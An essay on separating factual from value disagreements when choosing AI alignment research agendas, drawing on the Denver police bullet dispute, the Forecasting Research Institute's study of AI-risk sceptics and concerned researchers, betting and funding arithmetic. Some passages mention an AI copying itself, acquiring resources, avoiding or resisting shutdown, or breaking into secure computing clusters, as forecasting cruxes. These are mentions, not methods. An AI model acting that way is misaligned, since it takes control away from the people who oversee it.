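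Swapping one estimate at a time can miss a combination that would change someone's conclusion. If B had put d at 70 days, adopting A's b would give B −0.1 and adopting A's u would give −0.4, but adopting both would give +0.1. Swapping also can't test an estimate that both people share, so it helps to have somebody else check the numbers. If each lost day actually adds only 0.002 points of risk, B's other figures give N = +0.02, and B should support the project.

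### Choosing a bullet in Denver

Psychologists have tried separating facts from values in a public dispute. In 1974 the Denver police decided to change their handgun ammunition because they thought ordinary round-nosed bullets too often failed to stop a person from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, claiming that it flattened on impact, which made it better at stopping people and less likely to pass through them or ricochet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused worse injuries. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

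Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe a dispute over police bullets in which Hammond and his colleague Adelman intervened, in work published in 1976. People were arguing for or against each bullet as a whole, which mixed up what a police bullet should do with what each bullet actually does. Hammond and Adelman thought that policymakers had ended up judging ballistics without being qualified to, while ballistics experts were making policy and doing it poorly.

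Hammond and Adelman gave the policymakers and the ballistics experts separate jobs. They first identified three effects that mattered to the policymakers: how well a bullet stops someone, how likely it is to injure them seriously, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. Hammond and Adelman gave the three aims equal weight and combined the weights with the ratings. The bullet this method selected was better at stopping people than the standard one, less likely to cause injury, and less of a threat to bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it, and the police began using it.

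Invented scores show what the weights do. Let each bullet have a score from 0 to 100 for stopping power, avoiding injury and sparing bystanders, with higher always better:

| Bullet | Three scores | Total with equal weights | Total with half the weight on stopping power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40, 35, 35 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
| X | 80, 40, 40 | 53.3 | 60 |
| Y | 50, 60, 60 | 56.7 | 55 |

People who weight the aims differently will disagree about X and Y, but none of them should keep the standard bullet, because it is worst on every score. The bullet actually recommended in Denver was also better than the old one on every score, so part of the success there came from having an option that both sides could see as an improvement, whatever weights they preferred.

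Giving every aim equal weight is also a value judgment. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell almost together. If those two aims and stopping power each get a third of the weight, avoiding harm therefore gets about two thirds in total, which may be a good choice for a police force.

*Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* argues more generally that people who don't handle uncertainty with explicit methods fail to separate facts from values, which wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes. The Denver case supports this when experts have something to measure. People can test a bullet by firing it into a test material and looking at the hole, but nobody can run an equivalent test for d. An alignment dispute may therefore be just as hard to resolve after people have separated the facts from the values.

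### Eight weeks of arguing about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) shows how much disagreement can remain after a careful attempt to find cruxes. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

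For eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start and the end, everyone estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

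| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change had little to do with the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

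The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, nearly all of them about whether an event would happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, they forecast the probability of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

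Arithmetic partly explains why the effect is so small. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of what they would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) · P(catastrophe if it happens) + P(no event) · P(catastrophe if it doesn't)

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The median sceptic gave the METR finding only a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate to 1%. The median concerned participant would still put the risk at 25% after the same finding. The two groups' estimates converge little on average, partly because the sceptics thought the finding so unlikely, but most of the gap would remain even if the finding occurred.

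Several popular topics were less informative. Learning that American economic growth would be faster by 2030, or that the government would require model testing, would not change the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. The questions that mattered most to concerned participants tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A research programme that resolved one group's uncertainty might therefore not change the other group's views.

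Broadening the question reduced the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group more than eight weeks of argument had. When asked how likely a wider set of terrible outcomes was over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The median date by which the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing.

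The gap may also matter less for choosing an agenda than its size suggests. At the end, the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics'. But a sceptic who divides b, h and o by 170 gets a value of N that is 170 times smaller and has the same sign. So the two groups could rank alignment agendas in the same order, although they would disagree about whether to work on alignment or on malaria. One participant thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

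In later work from the institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested another way to find informative questions by having experts draw simplified networks showing how the answer to one question should change the forecast for the next. The original team then published a peer-reviewed article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). No published study seems to have put researchers with rival alignment agendas through the same process. That would be worth doing, since they might agree about more of the background than the forecasters did.

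### Where the method breaks down

A and B can fill in the formula honestly and still get the answer they wanted. Suppose A concedes B's figure of 90 days, which makes N −0.1. If A then raises the chance of timely use from 50% to 56%, N goes back up to +0.02. Nobody could show that 56% was wrong, and A might sincerely believe it. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) reviews psychologists' work on how bias affects the way people interpret research. Bias can affect estimates even more when no research constrains them. A and B can protect themselves a little by giving all their estimates to a third person before anyone calculates N, and by explaining any later change in writing.

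People may also not know their own cruxes. In the forecasting study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether people they respected would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 6% if leading alignment researchers became less worried. This is reasonable if those researchers would change their minds only because of important new evidence, but it leaves the evidence unspecified. The researchers may also be waiting for each other to change their minds.

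Two people can share a crux but understand it differently. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary couldn't tell how hard the METR test was supposed to be. It might require only that copies of an AI start a replacement when someone shuts one copy down, or it might require the AI to break into secure private computing clusters and run itself there, which is much harder. Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that people's expectations affected how they imagined the events. A worried person told that an AI had resisted being shut down may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically meets the definition.

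Hammond's laboratory research found that people also disagree because they apply their own rules inconsistently. Experimenters paired people who judged the same kind of problem by different rules, without telling them that the rules differed. As the pairs worked through a series of problems, their rules became more alike, but they kept disagreeing, and inconsistency in applying the new rules accounted for more of the conflict than the difference between the rules did. A and B might likewise agree on every number and still recommend different projects if they never do the calculation.

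The sorting can fail because facts and values aren't always separable. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, discusses a science court, where scientists would argue over a disputed fact in front of judges. He points out that it is inherently hard to show that something has no effect. If an opponent of apple juice claimed that five gallons a year was harmful, its makers would struggle to prove that it wasn't. A has the same difficulty with B's investors. If d counts as zero until somebody proves otherwise, A will win nearly every such dispute. If A has to prove that d is small, B will win nearly every one. Choosing between these rules means deciding which mistake would be worse, so inductive risk also affects a question that looked purely factual.

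Values also affect which facts are available. Douglas notes that people widely accept a role for values in choosing which projects to pursue, even when they want to keep values out of testing theories. AI laboratories have put far more effort into testing whether safety methods work than into studying how investors react to them. A and B therefore have much better evidence about b than about d, although they disagree about d. If they focused on the estimate with the best evidence, they would spend their time on b instead of d.

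### Acting while people still disagree

A and B may finish the whole procedure and still disagree about d. They can bet on it, or at least on events that each would predict differently. Suppose that B sees a 60% chance that a company will advertise agents that admit mistakes within a year of the method's publication, while A sees 20%. They agree that A will pay B $60 if it happens and B will pay A $40 if it doesn't. Each then expects to gain $20:

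- B: 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = +20
- A: 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = +20

The outcome won't reveal d, but someone who keeps losing such bets has reason to trust their estimate of d less. Betting on the catastrophe itself is awkward because the winner couldn't collect. To get around this, the sceptic can pay first, and the worried person can repay a larger sum later if nothing has happened. People who dislike gambling can publish dated forecasts, which provide much of the same information.

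Funders can also spread effort across agendas, which can make sense even if they think one is better. Suppose an agenda's benefit grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, so doubling the benefit takes four times as many people. A funder has ten researchers and thinks one agenda would produce twice the benefit of another with the same number of researchers. Putting all ten on the better agenda gives 2 × √10, or 6.3 units of benefit. Putting eight on it and two on the other gives 2 × √8 + √2, or 7.1.

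This works when both agendas help. It does much less for A and B, because B thinks the project is harmful. A funder who trusted them equally would average +0.7 and −0.7 and get zero, and half of a project worth zero is still worth zero. They would do better to change the project. Suppose the team gave the method to safety staff at the AI companies first and published it much later. A thinks this would lower u to 0.45 and d to 2 days. B thinks it would lower u to 0.38 and d to 15 days. The results are

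- A: 2 × 0.45 − 2 × 0.01 − 0.2 = +0.68
- B: 1 × 0.38 − 15 × 0.01 − 0.2 = +0.03

A and B learned from the swap which part of the project to change. A gives up almost nothing, and B now narrowly supports the project. They still disagree about investors, but they can start without settling that.

Bets and better forecasts will not resolve disagreements over values. According to Dhami and Mumpower, Adelman later concluded from Denver that policymakers should be responsible for the value judgments and technical experts for the factual ones. Denver had an elected council to make the value judgments. An alignment agenda may affect people in every country, and no body represents them all, so in practice whoever pays for the research or runs the company makes the choice.

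People who choose between research agendas can at least make their value judgments openly. A foundation could state how much weight it gives to future generations and how much risk it would accept to get a cure sooner, and ask researchers only for the factual estimates. It could then publish which grants would change under other weights. Critics could focus on the facts if hardly any grants would change, or object to the weights without having to dispute anyone's experiments if many would.
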